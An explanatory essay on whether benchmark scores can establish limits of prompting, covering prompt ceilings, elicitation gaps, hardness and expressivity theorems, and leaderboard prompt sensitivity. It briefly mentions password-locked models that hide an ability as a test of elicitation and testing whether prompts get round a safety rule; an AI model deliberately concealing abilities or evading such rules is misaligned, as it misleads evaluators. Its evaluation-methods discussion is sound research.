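# Can standardised benchmarks establish the limits of prompt engineering and custom instructions?

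## What would a limit on prompting be, and what can a test score say about it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that stay fixed while people use it. It also depends on the prompt, which can change with each use and is all the text the model is given for a task, including instructions, examples and the question. A chatbot user usually writes only part of the prompt, because the application adds its own text before the user's question.

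Prompt engineering means changing the prompt, by hand or automatically, to get better output from a model without changing its weights. A user might add three worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step. Custom instructions are text that a user, developer or team sets once and the software adds to every request, such as a note about the user's job in a chatbot's settings or a file of project rules for a coding assistant. Fine-tuning changes the weights through extra training, either on examples or by reward.

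Researchers compare models and methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Evaluators use the term elicitation for every effort to get a model to show what it can do, including better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. Users want to know when another rewrite of the prompt stops being worth the time, and evaluators want to know whether the score they got is the most the model can do. Both tend to look to benchmark scores for the answer.

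Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort incoming letters into twelve categories. With a plain prompt, the model sorts 62% of the letters correctly. The staff then try 200 prompts on one batch of letters (the development set), pick the best, and score it once on 500 letters that weren't used to choose it (the test set). It gets 68%. Finally, they fine-tune the model on a few thousand other letters, and it gets 81% on the same test set. These three scores don't show that 68% is the most prompting can achieve on this job.

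### The prompt ceiling

"Tops out" needs a definition. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, treats prompt writing as a maximisation problem: among the available prompts, find the one with the highest expected score over a distribution of tasks, within a budget of test runs. The prompt ceiling is the height of that maximum if the budget were no obstacle. Let P be the set of allowed prompts, T the distribution of tasks, and s(p, x) the score, from 0 to 1, of the model's answer to task x under prompt p. Each prompt then has an expected score

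V(p) = E[s(p, x)], with x drawn from T,

and the ceiling is the largest of these:

C(P, T) = max V(p), over every p in P.

E is an average over all the tasks that T could supply and over the randomness in the model's answers, since the same prompt often gets different answers on different runs. For the insurance company, T is the stream of letters it will receive, and the 500 test letters are only a sample of it. The distinction matters because any competent model will score close to 100% on the test letters if the prompt lists each one with its category.

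Something close to this happened in a competition described in *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026). Models had to decide whether one algebraic law implies another, and each entrant submitted a text of at most 10 kilobytes to be given to the model with every problem. With one entrant's text, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.0% on one public list of problems and 56.3% on another, the same as its score on the second list with no added text. Cázares reports a sample of 20 problems for these runs, which doesn't fit a score like 99.0%, so the figures are little more than an illustration.

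Changing any part of the definition can change the ceiling. If the company allows longer prompts, that can raise the ceiling but not lower it, because all the short prompts remain available. But the best prompt becomes harder to find. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the fragments in which it reads text) can receive about 10^470 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and the company tried 200. Longer prompts can also do worse in practice. The longest text Cázares tested scored 54% on 50 problems, the lowest score he tabulated for gpt-oss-120b, while the model without any added text scored 59.75% on 400 problems.

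The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose it sorts each letter three times, and the company counts a success if any answer is right. If every letter had the same 62% chance of being sorted correctly on each attempt, the score would rise to about 95% (1 − 0.38³). If the model always got the same letters right, the score would stay at 62%. Real models fall somewhere in between, and a right answer among the three helps the company only if it can tell which one is right.

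*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) illustrates how far such conditions can shift a result. On one set of questions, the strongest of ten models solved 44 in a single attempt in May. Nine days later, the strongest of three models solved 75 with twenty attempts at each question, and by late September a single attempt solved 91. The researchers warn against comparing these stages directly, because the models, the number of attempts, and access to the internet and code execution all changed. A limit based on the mid-May scores would have reflected the conditions of that week.

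A model's score can also depend on how long its output is allowed to be. Cázares ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, with the same prompt under two caps on output length. At 2,048 tokens it scored 50%, because it ran out of room partway through its reasoning and defaulted to answering "true" to everything. At 8,192 tokens it scored 85%, on a sample of only 20 problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, concludes more generally that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it states how the model was prompted and run.

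Custom instructions have their own limit, which can't be higher than the limit for prompts tailored to each request. One standing text has to serve every request, whereas a tailored prompt can change with each one, so the best tailored prompts score at least as well on average as the best single text. Cázares merged two texts with opposite strengths, and the result scored near the midpoint of the two. One text got 58.3% of the true implications and 84.6% of the false ones right, the other got 79.2% and 65.4%, and the merged text got 70.8% and 76.9%.

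### What 62%, 68% and 81% show

The word "limit" can refer to at least three quantities, which people often confuse. The best found score is the highest score that a particular search reached, measured on tasks the search did not use. The prompt ceiling is the highest expected score that any allowed prompt could reach. The third quantity is the most the model can do by any means, including fine-tuning, tools and extra attempts. A search can't find a prompt that is truly better than the prompt ceiling, and the ceiling can't exceed the third quantity. The company has measured its best found score and has only lower bounds for the other two.

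One prompt, which somebody wrote without much thought, gets about 62%. That score is useful mainly as a starting point, so the company can see what the later work added.

The 68% is the score of the best prompt found. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, similarly describes the outcome of a prompt search as the best prompt "observed until the search stops". With 500 test letters, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the prompt's true score probably lies between 64% and 72%. The ceiling is at least as high as that true score, but the 68% doesn't show how much higher it could be.

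The 68% is credible only because the company measured it on new letters. Luck would have inflated the winning score on the development set. If all 200 prompts had a true score of 62% and the staff tested each one on a different set of 100 letters, the luckiest would score around 75%. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 0.40 to 0.80 on the development set, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test set.

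Researchers can easily mistake the best score they have found for a ceiling. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested five prompts on nine models and measured how closely the models' radio messages matched reference messages. The three lightest prompts tied at about 0.244 on a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1. Adding a strict set of rules lowered the score to 0.216, and the fifth prompt did badly on every measure. The paper concludes that prompt engineering for this task reaches a ceiling early. Its results show that adding constraints didn't help, but five prompts are too few to establish a limit for all the others. The paper's own table also shows that adding worked examples, which are part of the prompt, raised the lightest version's score from 0.216 to 0.244.

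The fine-tuned model's score of 81% shows that the letters contain enough information to sort about four in five correctly, so missing information can't be why the prompts reach only 68%. If the fine-tuned model counts as the same model, the score also shows an elicitation gap of at least 13 points. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score the same model could reach with more or better elicitation. The 81% doesn't show that 68% is the limit of prompting, because some untried prompt might reach 81% or more.

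That proviso is contentious. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent abilities, which prompting or directly adjusting a model's internal signals can bring out, from absent ones, which the model has to learn through training. We can't tell from the 81% score whether the few thousand letters brought out a skill the model already had or taught it the company's filing habits.

The same work defines a capability as an average over many similar tasks and prompts that stays above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. By that standard, the 68% prompt wouldn't count for much if its score depended on its exact wording. The choice of definition strongly affects what a benchmark can establish, because a sample gives a much better estimate of an average than of a maximum. For example, a survey of 200 people gives a decent estimate of the average height in a country but a poor one of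 the height of its tallest inhabitant.

### Showing an ability and showing a limit

A good score can establish that some prompt works, but a limit is a claim about every prompt, including those nobody has tried, so one better prompt refutes it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen (Gwern, 2020) made this point about OpenAI's GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means collecting a model's outputs. He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he had nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

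Gwern's *GPT 3*, a page about those experiments, gives examples that support this. GPT-3 had scored below chance on Word in Context, a benchmark on the meanings of words, and better prompts raised its score above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail, using a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them.

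Later work on newer models mostly supports him. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' grasp of language both by asking for judgements and by reading off the probabilities the models assign to sentences. The judgements were the poorer guide, so a model that fails when asked may still have the linguistic knowledge in its probabilities. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), researchers collected 300 ordinary answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no solution that lacked a chain of cause and effect. They then explicitly asked each model for such solutions 30 times, to check that it was able to produce them. They interpret the results as showing that the models had learned these solutions but didn't express them. The researchers hadn't registered this check in advance and counted its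 results afterwards, so it carries less weight than the main experiment.

The remark still overstates how well a test can show that an ability is present. In Cázares's tests, gpt-oss-120b without any added text got 82.6% of the true implications right but only 38.0% of the false ones. It was leaning towards answering "true", so the first figure doesn't show that it knows algebra. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, lists lucky guesses and memorised solutions among the ways to score well for the wrong reason. A score shows an ability only when the test has ruled these out.

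The remark is correct about absence if "prove" has its mathematical meaning, since only a theorem can cover every prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) is part of the work that looks for such theorems. But people rarely need proof in that sense, and Gwern himself treated failure as some evidence of absence. He tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities the model gave to each answer. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he put in the prompt. If the model had partly learned the task, they would have shifted at least a little.

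### When failure counts as evidence

How much a failed search reveals depends on how likely it was to find a good prompt if one existed. Suppose the insurance company's staff think there is a 50% chance that some allowed prompt would score 75% or more, but the best prompt they find scores 68%. If their search had a 90% chance of finding such a prompt when one exists, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If the search had a 20% chance, the probability falls only to about 44%.

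The count of 200 prompts doesn't show which case they are in. If the prompts were drawn independently from one source, another 200 from that source would have a one in two chance of containing a new best (ignoring ties), though the improvement might be tiny. If all 200 were rewordings of a single idea, they give no information about prompts built on a different one.

An evaluator can roughly measure the strength of a search by trying it where the answer is known. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities evaluators already understand, and suggests a test on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It would also like a second team to try to beat the first team's score. METR calls its guidelines informed guesses and concedes in its overview of them that the procedure can underestimate a model's abilities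 if evaluators miss an easy fix, or overestimate them if evaluators excuse a real failure.

Failed prompts are also better evidence of a limit when they vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested eight ways of prompting a model to draw at random from a stated distribution, one draw per request, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and telling the model about its bias. The error, measured from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all eight. When the model was asked to describe the same distribution in a single answer, the error was 0.03. Gwern's warning applies here, since anyone who had seen only the draws would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the information. The eight failures are still decent evidence of a limit on drawing one sample at a time, because the approaches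 differed in kind and the accurate description ruled out ignorance as the explanation, though another approach could still work.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant difference between three prompt conditions for any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. For the small models, the researchers also tested whether the conditions were equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. None of the nine tests established equivalence, so the lack of a significant difference may only reflect noisy scores. The frontier models scored 97 to 99% under every condition. For them, the test does limit how much a better prompt could add, but only because scores cannot exceed 100%, which left at most three points to gain.

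Sometimes the task itself sets the limit. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to predict fans' ratings of an event from what they wrote about it. Predictions came within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time with an unoptimised prompt and 69% with a customised one. Part of the remaining error came from a bias in how the model read the text, which prompt design could correct. The rest came from fans who wrote about one thing and based their rating on another. If two people write the same words but give ratings far apart, no prompt can be right about both, and we can know this without trying 10^470 prompts. But the two-point gain from prompting wouldn't establish such a limit without evidence about the inputs.

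Where neither the scale nor the inputs set a cap, an evaluator can make a smaller claim. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for hacking, treats a developer's capability test as a lower bound, because other people may elicit more. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses elicitation to set an upper bound on what a specified group could achieve. If a test team of 100 full-time contractors is larger and more skilled than the lone attackers it stands in for, the attackers will probably fail wherever the team does. Redwood Research doesn't think a developer could set such a bound for the whole machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving.

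If it follows the rules for a fair test of elicitation, the insurance company could defend the smaller claim that its own staff, with the same tools and another month, would be unlikely to find a prompt that scores much above 68%. That may be all it needs to decide whether to pay for fine-tuning.

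## What does theory prove about the limits of prompting?

Suppose a model reads only two symbols, 0 and 1, and every prompt must be exactly ten symbols long. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such prompts. A set of twenty yes/no questions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible answer keys. If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, each prompt leads to one set of twenty answers. The 1,024 prompts can therefore match at most 1,024 answer keys, about 0.1% of them, whatever the model's weights are.

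The counting argument also holds at realistic sizes. The insurance company's 500 test letters can be sorted into twelve categories in about 10^540 ways, but there are only about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so those prompts can produce at most one in 10^70 of the possible sortings.

That proves that prompting has limits, but it gives the company no figure. The count doesn't show whether any prompt produces the correct sorting. The odds are probably better than one in 10^70, because the correct sorting follows rules that a person could write down (letters about burst pipes are home claims), while nearly all the others follow no such rules. The count also treats a prompt that sorts 499 of the 500 letters correctly as a failure, though a benchmark would score it at 99.8%.

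### Easy to check, hard to find

The direct way to find the prompt ceiling is to test every allowed prompt, which is feasible for 1,024 prompts but not for 10^470. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that no efficient method works in general, provided that most computer scientists are right about a famous open problem.

A hard prompt is a prompt made of ordinary text. In the paper's set-up, a task is a list of questions with reference answers, and the same prompt goes before every question. The researchers measure failure by the loss, which for one question is −ln of the probability that the model gives exactly the reference answer. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to give that answer, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it does so half the time. They then ask whether, for a given model and task, any hard prompt within a given length limit reaches a target loss. The length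 limit is a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, such as its square.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A yes/no problem is in the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is the prompt itself, since anyone can run the model with it and check the loss. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every NP problem. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do.

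The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle long known to be NP-complete. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". For any such puzzle, the researchers construct a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) whose vocabulary has one symbol for each variable and one for each clause. A variable counts as true if its symbol takes up a large enough share of the prompt, and as false if its symbol is missing. With six variables and six clauses, a prompt that makes only A and C true consists of eighteen copies of A's symbol and eighteen of C's.

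The model's task is to list the clause symbols in order, and it is likely to produce the next one only if the prompt satisfies the current clause. So a prompt that reaches the target loss exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The only exceptions are solutions in which every variable has the same value, which a computer can check separately. The result holds even for a task with a single question, and for a model that always picks its most probable next token.

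This is a formal counterpart to Gwern's remark about presence and absence. Producing a prompt that scores 75% proves that one exists, but if none exists, there may be no short proof of that. Most computer scientists doubt that short proofs always exist for instances of NP-complete problems that have no solution.

The theorem still doesn't show that the search is hard for the company's model, because the transformer and its vocabulary are part of the problem and both grow with the puzzle they encode. NP-completeness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, but one fixed model with a maximum prompt length has a finite number of prompts. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely solve large 3-SAT puzzles from checking computer chips. The researchers add that their hardness results apply only to finding the best prompt overall. Most practical searches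 settle for a prompt that small changes don't improve.

### When the prompt is too short or too long

The same researchers prove that, for some lists of questions, text prompts can't steer any transformer to every possible set of answers if the answers can be any length. They pick two questions and show that the model's outputs after them become more and more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't give a different long answer to each. If the answers have a maximum length, then for almost any list of questions the researchers can design a transformer that some prompt will steer to whatever answers they choose.

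The cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer takes a weighted average over the text so far before it produces the next token. If a ten-token prompt comes before a very long answer, the prompt eventually makes up a tiny part of that average. The researchers prove that when prompts grow more slowly than answers, the improvement in average loss per token shrinks towards zero. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question makes up a tiny part of the average, and the model gives nearly the same output for any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. For N such questions with different answers, the loss can't fall much below ln N, which is about what the model would get by ignoring the question and giving each answer a probability of 1/N.

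Prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer's can avoid both problems, but the proofs cover only transformers designed for the purpose.

These results apply once the lengths are extreme enough, and those lengths could be far beyond any that a real model handles. The estimate of how fast a question's influence fades contains the factor e^u, where u is a cap on the scores from which the model computes its attention weights. If scores can reach 20, the factor is about 485 million, and it compounds from layer to layer. A trained model can also put most of its attention on one distant token, so a line at the top of a chat can still matter pages later. The theorems also concern the probability of one exact text, while a mathematics benchmark accepts any solution that ends in the right number. The company's answers are category names a few tokens long, so the result on short prompts and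 long answers doesn't apply to its letters.

The paper includes a small test on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt gave a hint specific to each problem, about a tenth as long as the solution. The long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table gives the number of problems solved in one attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
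|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Medium | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it supports the theory only weakly. They condensed the hints from the reference solutions, so the medium prompt's advantage mainly shows that knowing how a problem is solved helps. Writing such a prompt for a new problem would require solving it first. The long prompt did worse than the tailored hints, and in one case a model applied a counting method from another problem to a question about logarithms. But it did far better than no prompt, so the added text hadn't obscured the question. The short prompt made no difference, even when each model had ten attempts. That agrees with the theory, although identical totals in all eight comparisons are odd for models whose answers vary from run to run.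 Models that already reason step by step would also gain little from a request to do so.

### How many tasks it takes to trust a prompt

If coin tosses decide the answer key for the twenty questions, and the model's answers under different prompts are unrelated to each other, the best of the 1,024 prompts will typically match 17 of the 20 answers. On twenty new questions it would get about ten right. Allowing longer prompts widens this gap, because there are more of them and the best one matches more answers by chance.

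*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* turns this into a bound. Let N be the number of tasks in the development set, L the maximum length of a prompt in tokens, and T the size of the vocabulary. With probability 1 − δ, the share of tasks that a prompt solves in the development set differs from its true share by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N,

for every prompt of up to L tokens at once. Take prompts of up to 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05. To guarantee a gap of no more than five points, the company would need about 3.6 million letters. With fewer than about 8,900, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

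The bound is this loose because it also covers all the prompts nobody tried. If the company had fixed its 200 prompts in advance and tested them on 500 development letters, a standard calculation would limit the largest gap to about 9.5 points with the same confidence. That guarantee doesn't hold for searches that write new prompts in response to earlier scores. The separate test set avoids this problem because the company scores only one prompt on it, and the error is about four points.

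The researchers also prove that the dependence on prompt length is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct a transformer that has memorised a code in which each prompt stands for one possible development set. Given the prompt for a set, the transformer gets every task in that set right and nearly all others wrong. With 500 tasks and a vocabulary of 50,000, by their formula, 231 tokens are enough for a gap of 95 points. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a guarantee that covers every model and every kind of task therefore needs at least as many tasks as the prompt has tokens, though a particular model may generalise from far fewer.

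### Language as a narrow channel

Even a perfect model will make mistakes if the prompt leaves out information it needs. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats language as a communication channel with limited capacity and calculates how much the missing information worsens performance.

In one of their examples, a patient reports pain to a language model, which has to predict how strong the treatment should be. The true severity θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ideal prediction is a bell curve centred on θ, whose variance σ² represents biological uncertainty. But the patient reports a whole number from 1 to 10. Everyone from 0.6 up to 0.7 reports a 7, so the model can't distinguish 0.61 from 0.69.

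The best it can do is centre its own curve on the middle of the interval, at 0.65. Mguni and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted distribution matches the ideal one and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves with the same variance, centred on θ and μ, it is

(θ − μ)² / (2σ²).

When θ is spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, its average squared distance from the middle is 0.1²/12, or 1/1200. Dividing by 2σ² gives an average error of

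1/(2400σ²).

More data or a larger model cannot remove this floor, but it is low, equivalent to aiming about 0.03 off target on the scale from 0 to 1. If the patient could choose among 100 levels, the floor would be a hundred times lower. So this limit comes from the ten-point scale, and a patient who can write freely can say "about 6.4, worse at night".

Their general theorem concerns K equally likely tasks that differ enough for any compromise between two of them to cost an average error of at least δ. If at most B bits of information about the task reach the part of the system that does the work, the average error is at least

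δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K),

whenever that number is positive. With 1,024 possible tasks and 5 bits, the floor is 0.4δ. From 9 bits upwards the formula gives no floor at all. A prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,560 bits, so its length will hardly ever be the problem. The floor matters when the user leaves something out, or when software shortens or rewrites the prompt and loses it.

Mguni and colleagues also cover the case in which the prompt fully identifies the task. The communication floor then disappears, and any remaining error comes from the model itself or from restrictions on its output. People who tune a prompt for a benchmark are usually close to this case, because they work on one known task and can describe it at length. But a longer prompt can't supply information missing from the individual questions, as with the fans who wrote the same words but gave different ratings.

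Restrictions on output also set a minimum error. Suppose a safety rule stops a medical model from ever putting the probability that a case is urgent above 50%, and the right figure is 90%. The error is then at least about 0.37 on the same measure, however the doctor words the request. This minimum holds only if no prompt gets round the rule, and for a real model someone has to test that by trying to get round it.

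### Transformers that a prompt can program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single finite transformer can be Turing complete under prompting. For every function that a computer program can compute, some prompt makes this transformer compute it, on inputs of any length.

The prompt works as a program for a simple machine that Qiu and colleagues invented. The machine has two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a handful of instructions, such as move left, write a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell is 0, and halt. The transformer carries out the program one instruction at a time and writes each step into its chain of thought (the text it produces before its final answer), which it reads back to work out what is on the tapes. A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs at most on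 the order of t log t steps on Qiu and colleagues' machine. The transformer can't have memorised the answers, since there are infinitely many functions and it has finitely many weights, and the prompt can't list them because the inputs are unlimited.

The result doesn't hold without a chain of thought. Qiu and colleagues point out that a transformer that answers immediately can't even compute parity for inputs of every length. That may help explain why GPT-3 stayed at 50:50 on parity when Gwern looked at its probabilities for an immediate answer.

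A second group of proofs uses soft prompts. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before it processes the text. A soft prompt supplies vectors directly instead of words, and an algorithm can adjust them in tiny steps. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put such vectors into every layer of the network. They ranked this method highest in expressive power, followed by tuning only the input vectors and then by text prompts. In their tests, performance improved with longer prefixes up to 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly.

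In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a single attention head, one of the units that compute attention, can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, they show that the number of layers needs to grow only in proportion to the sequence's length. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) compares this with an apparently opposite result, that neither prompts nor prefixes can change how a model distributes its attention within the user's own text. Fine-tuning can, which makes prompting look weaker. Petrov resolves the conflict by showing that the prefix doesn't need to change this distribution, because attention can approximate smooth functions in another way. He concludes that prompting can be as expressive as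 retraining, but only "from a representational standpoint", meaning that a suitable prompt exists but not necessarily that anyone can find it.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that an untrained one-layer network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when it gets the right soft prompt. Hsu and Lai compute a separate prompt for each function by solving a system of equations, and the network then imitates a classical statistical method that averages over nearby examples. The prompt supplies everything specific to the function. Universality in this sense therefore doesn't show how much a trained model knows or how well it will sort letters.

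### Why both sets of results can be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the results cover different kinds of prompt. The counting argument largely doesn't apply to soft prompts, because each vector can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each carries 65,536. Chatbot users can type only text, so results about soft prompts don't apply to them directly. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, a review from December 2025, still listed prompting as unexplored for discrete functions, whose inputs and outputs are symbols such as text.

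Several positive results also depend on a model designed for the proof. Qiu and colleagues set out to show that one suitable transformer exists, so they could choose its weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses an eight-layer transformer with an unusual function in its first layer. The insurance company already has a model, which its developer trained to predict text, and no theorem shows that this model can run a tape machine from a prompt.

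The transformer designed by Qiu and colleagues also does arithmetic without rounding and uses an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. The question therefore can't lose influence, however long the prompt gets. In the proofs about overlong prompts, the question loses influence because every token gets at least a small share of attention.

Even a Turing-complete transformer can produce at most 1,024 answer keys if its prompts must be ten binary symbols long. It can run any program only because its prompts can grow with the program, and an answer key with no pattern needs a program about as long as the key itself. Most useful tasks do have patterns, so the number of possible prompts will seldom limit a real model.

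### What follows for a real model

The NP-completeness proof implies that, unless P = NP, no program can take any model and any task and efficiently certify that a given prompt is the best one. People can still find excellent prompts, and might even prove one optimal in a special case.

The difficulty is worse in principle if evaluators don't cap the chain of thought. For the transformer that Qiu and colleagues describe, deciding whether a given prompt ever leads to an answer amounts to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. In practice evaluators cap the output, so they can run the prompt and see whether it produces an answer within the limit. The prompt ceiling then depends on the cap, as Cázares's test with two output limits suggests.

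None of these theorems gives a ceiling for a named model on a named benchmark. Counting gives the share of answer keys that are out of reach, but not the best possible score on the benchmark's actual key. The results on length apply only above thresholds that nobody has calculated for a commercial model, and the communication floor depends on what the user leaves out. The Turing-complete transformer doesn't help the company either, since the company's model may be nothing like that transformer. To prove that 68% is the most a 100-token prompt can achieve, someone would have to rule out about 10^470 candidate prompts using facts about the model's weights or the letters in the answer key.

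## How much does a benchmark score depend on the prompt?

No theorem gives the prompt ceiling of a real model, so people turn to measured scores, which are easiest to find on public leaderboards. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same benchmarks. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a well-known leaderboard from Stanford University, usually gives every model the same questions in one fixed prompt, as do most other leaderboards.

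Giving every model the same prompt takes little effort, and nobody can accuse the organisers of writing a better prompt for one model than for another. But in the notation used earlier, the leaderboard then compares V(p) across models for only a single p, chosen in advance. If the insurance company tried six models on its letters with the plain prompt, it would learn which performs best with that prompt. Another model might do better once the staff had worked on the wording. For this reason, *DSPy* (2023), which introduced a software framework that builds and tunes prompts automatically, calls the question of how models compare on a benchmark underspecified. A well-defined question would also name the program that wraps the benchmark questions and the method that tuned its prompts.

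### Six models and five ways of asking

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, 2025) measured how much the prompt affects HELM scores. The Stanford team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini and two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. These date from May 2024 to August 2025 and are no longer the strongest models. The seven benchmarks had between 308 and 1,000 test questions each. MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics) are general. The other four are medical, with one on calculations, one on errors in clinical notes and two made up of exam questions.

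Each model answered every question under five prompting methods. The first was HELM's standard prompt, which doesn't ask for any reasoning. The second put HELM's instruction into DSPy's template, and the third also told the model to reason step by step before answering. The last two were prompt optimisers, programs that propose, test and select prompts automatically. One chose worked examples, and the other also chose the wording of the instruction. Both optimisers used only training questions, with some held back for comparing candidate prompts. HELM then scored all the answers in the same way.

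The average score over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with the standard prompt and 61.4% with the new template. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and the optimised prompts raised it to 66.3%. The optimised prompts were about 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's and the step-by-step prompt only about 160 tokens longer, so most of the extra text barely improved scores on these benchmarks. Under their best methods, Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, gained 2.3.

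Some scores changed far more than the rise from 60.5% to 61.4% suggests. On GPQA, Llama's score rose from 40.4% to 55.8% and o3 Mini's from 57.6% to 66.6% when the instruction was moved into the new template, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.5% to 41.7%. Aali and colleagues took some of the standard-prompt scores from HELM's public leaderboard instead of rerunning them, so the template may not account for all of these changes.

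Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best method. The change on MMLU-Pro involved the two strongest models:

| Prompting method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Same instruction, new template | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| Optimised examples | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| Optimised instruction and examples | 80.6% | 76.1% |

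o3 Mini leads by 0.8 points under the standard prompt, but Claude leads by 2.2 (80.6% to 78.4%) when each model's best score is used. Neither lead is reliable, because the margins of error (±2.4 to 3.1 points) overlap in both comparisons. The pattern across the table is more informative, with o3 Mini ahead under both prompts that don't ask for reasoning and Claude ahead by 3.5 to 4.5 points under all three that do. This is probably because the standard prompt let o3 Mini reason but made Claude answer immediately.

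Some of the other changes are better supported. GPT-4o trailed Gemini on GSM8K by 81.1% to 84.0%, then led by 90.7% to 84.2%, and that lead is well outside the margins of error. On the medical calculations, Claude went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 ahead. The small lead could easily be chance, but closing the 13-point gap almost certainly wasn't. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B was about 20 points behind Llama with the standard prompt and drew level under the best methods, although Llama is roughly 18 times larger. o3 Mini still had the best average rank across all seven benchmarks, but its advantage shrank.

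A changed ranking can mean very little when scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with generic and more specific prompts. The typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by as many as seven places, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model several places in the middle of the table. The strong and weak models stayed apart whichever prompt the researchers used.

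Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) report much less stable rankings in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They tuned the prompt separately for each of five anonymised models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five in-house tasks from the software company SAP. To compare the rankings before and after tuning, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. The average was 0.23, which means that on average about six of the ten pairs kept their order and four swapped.

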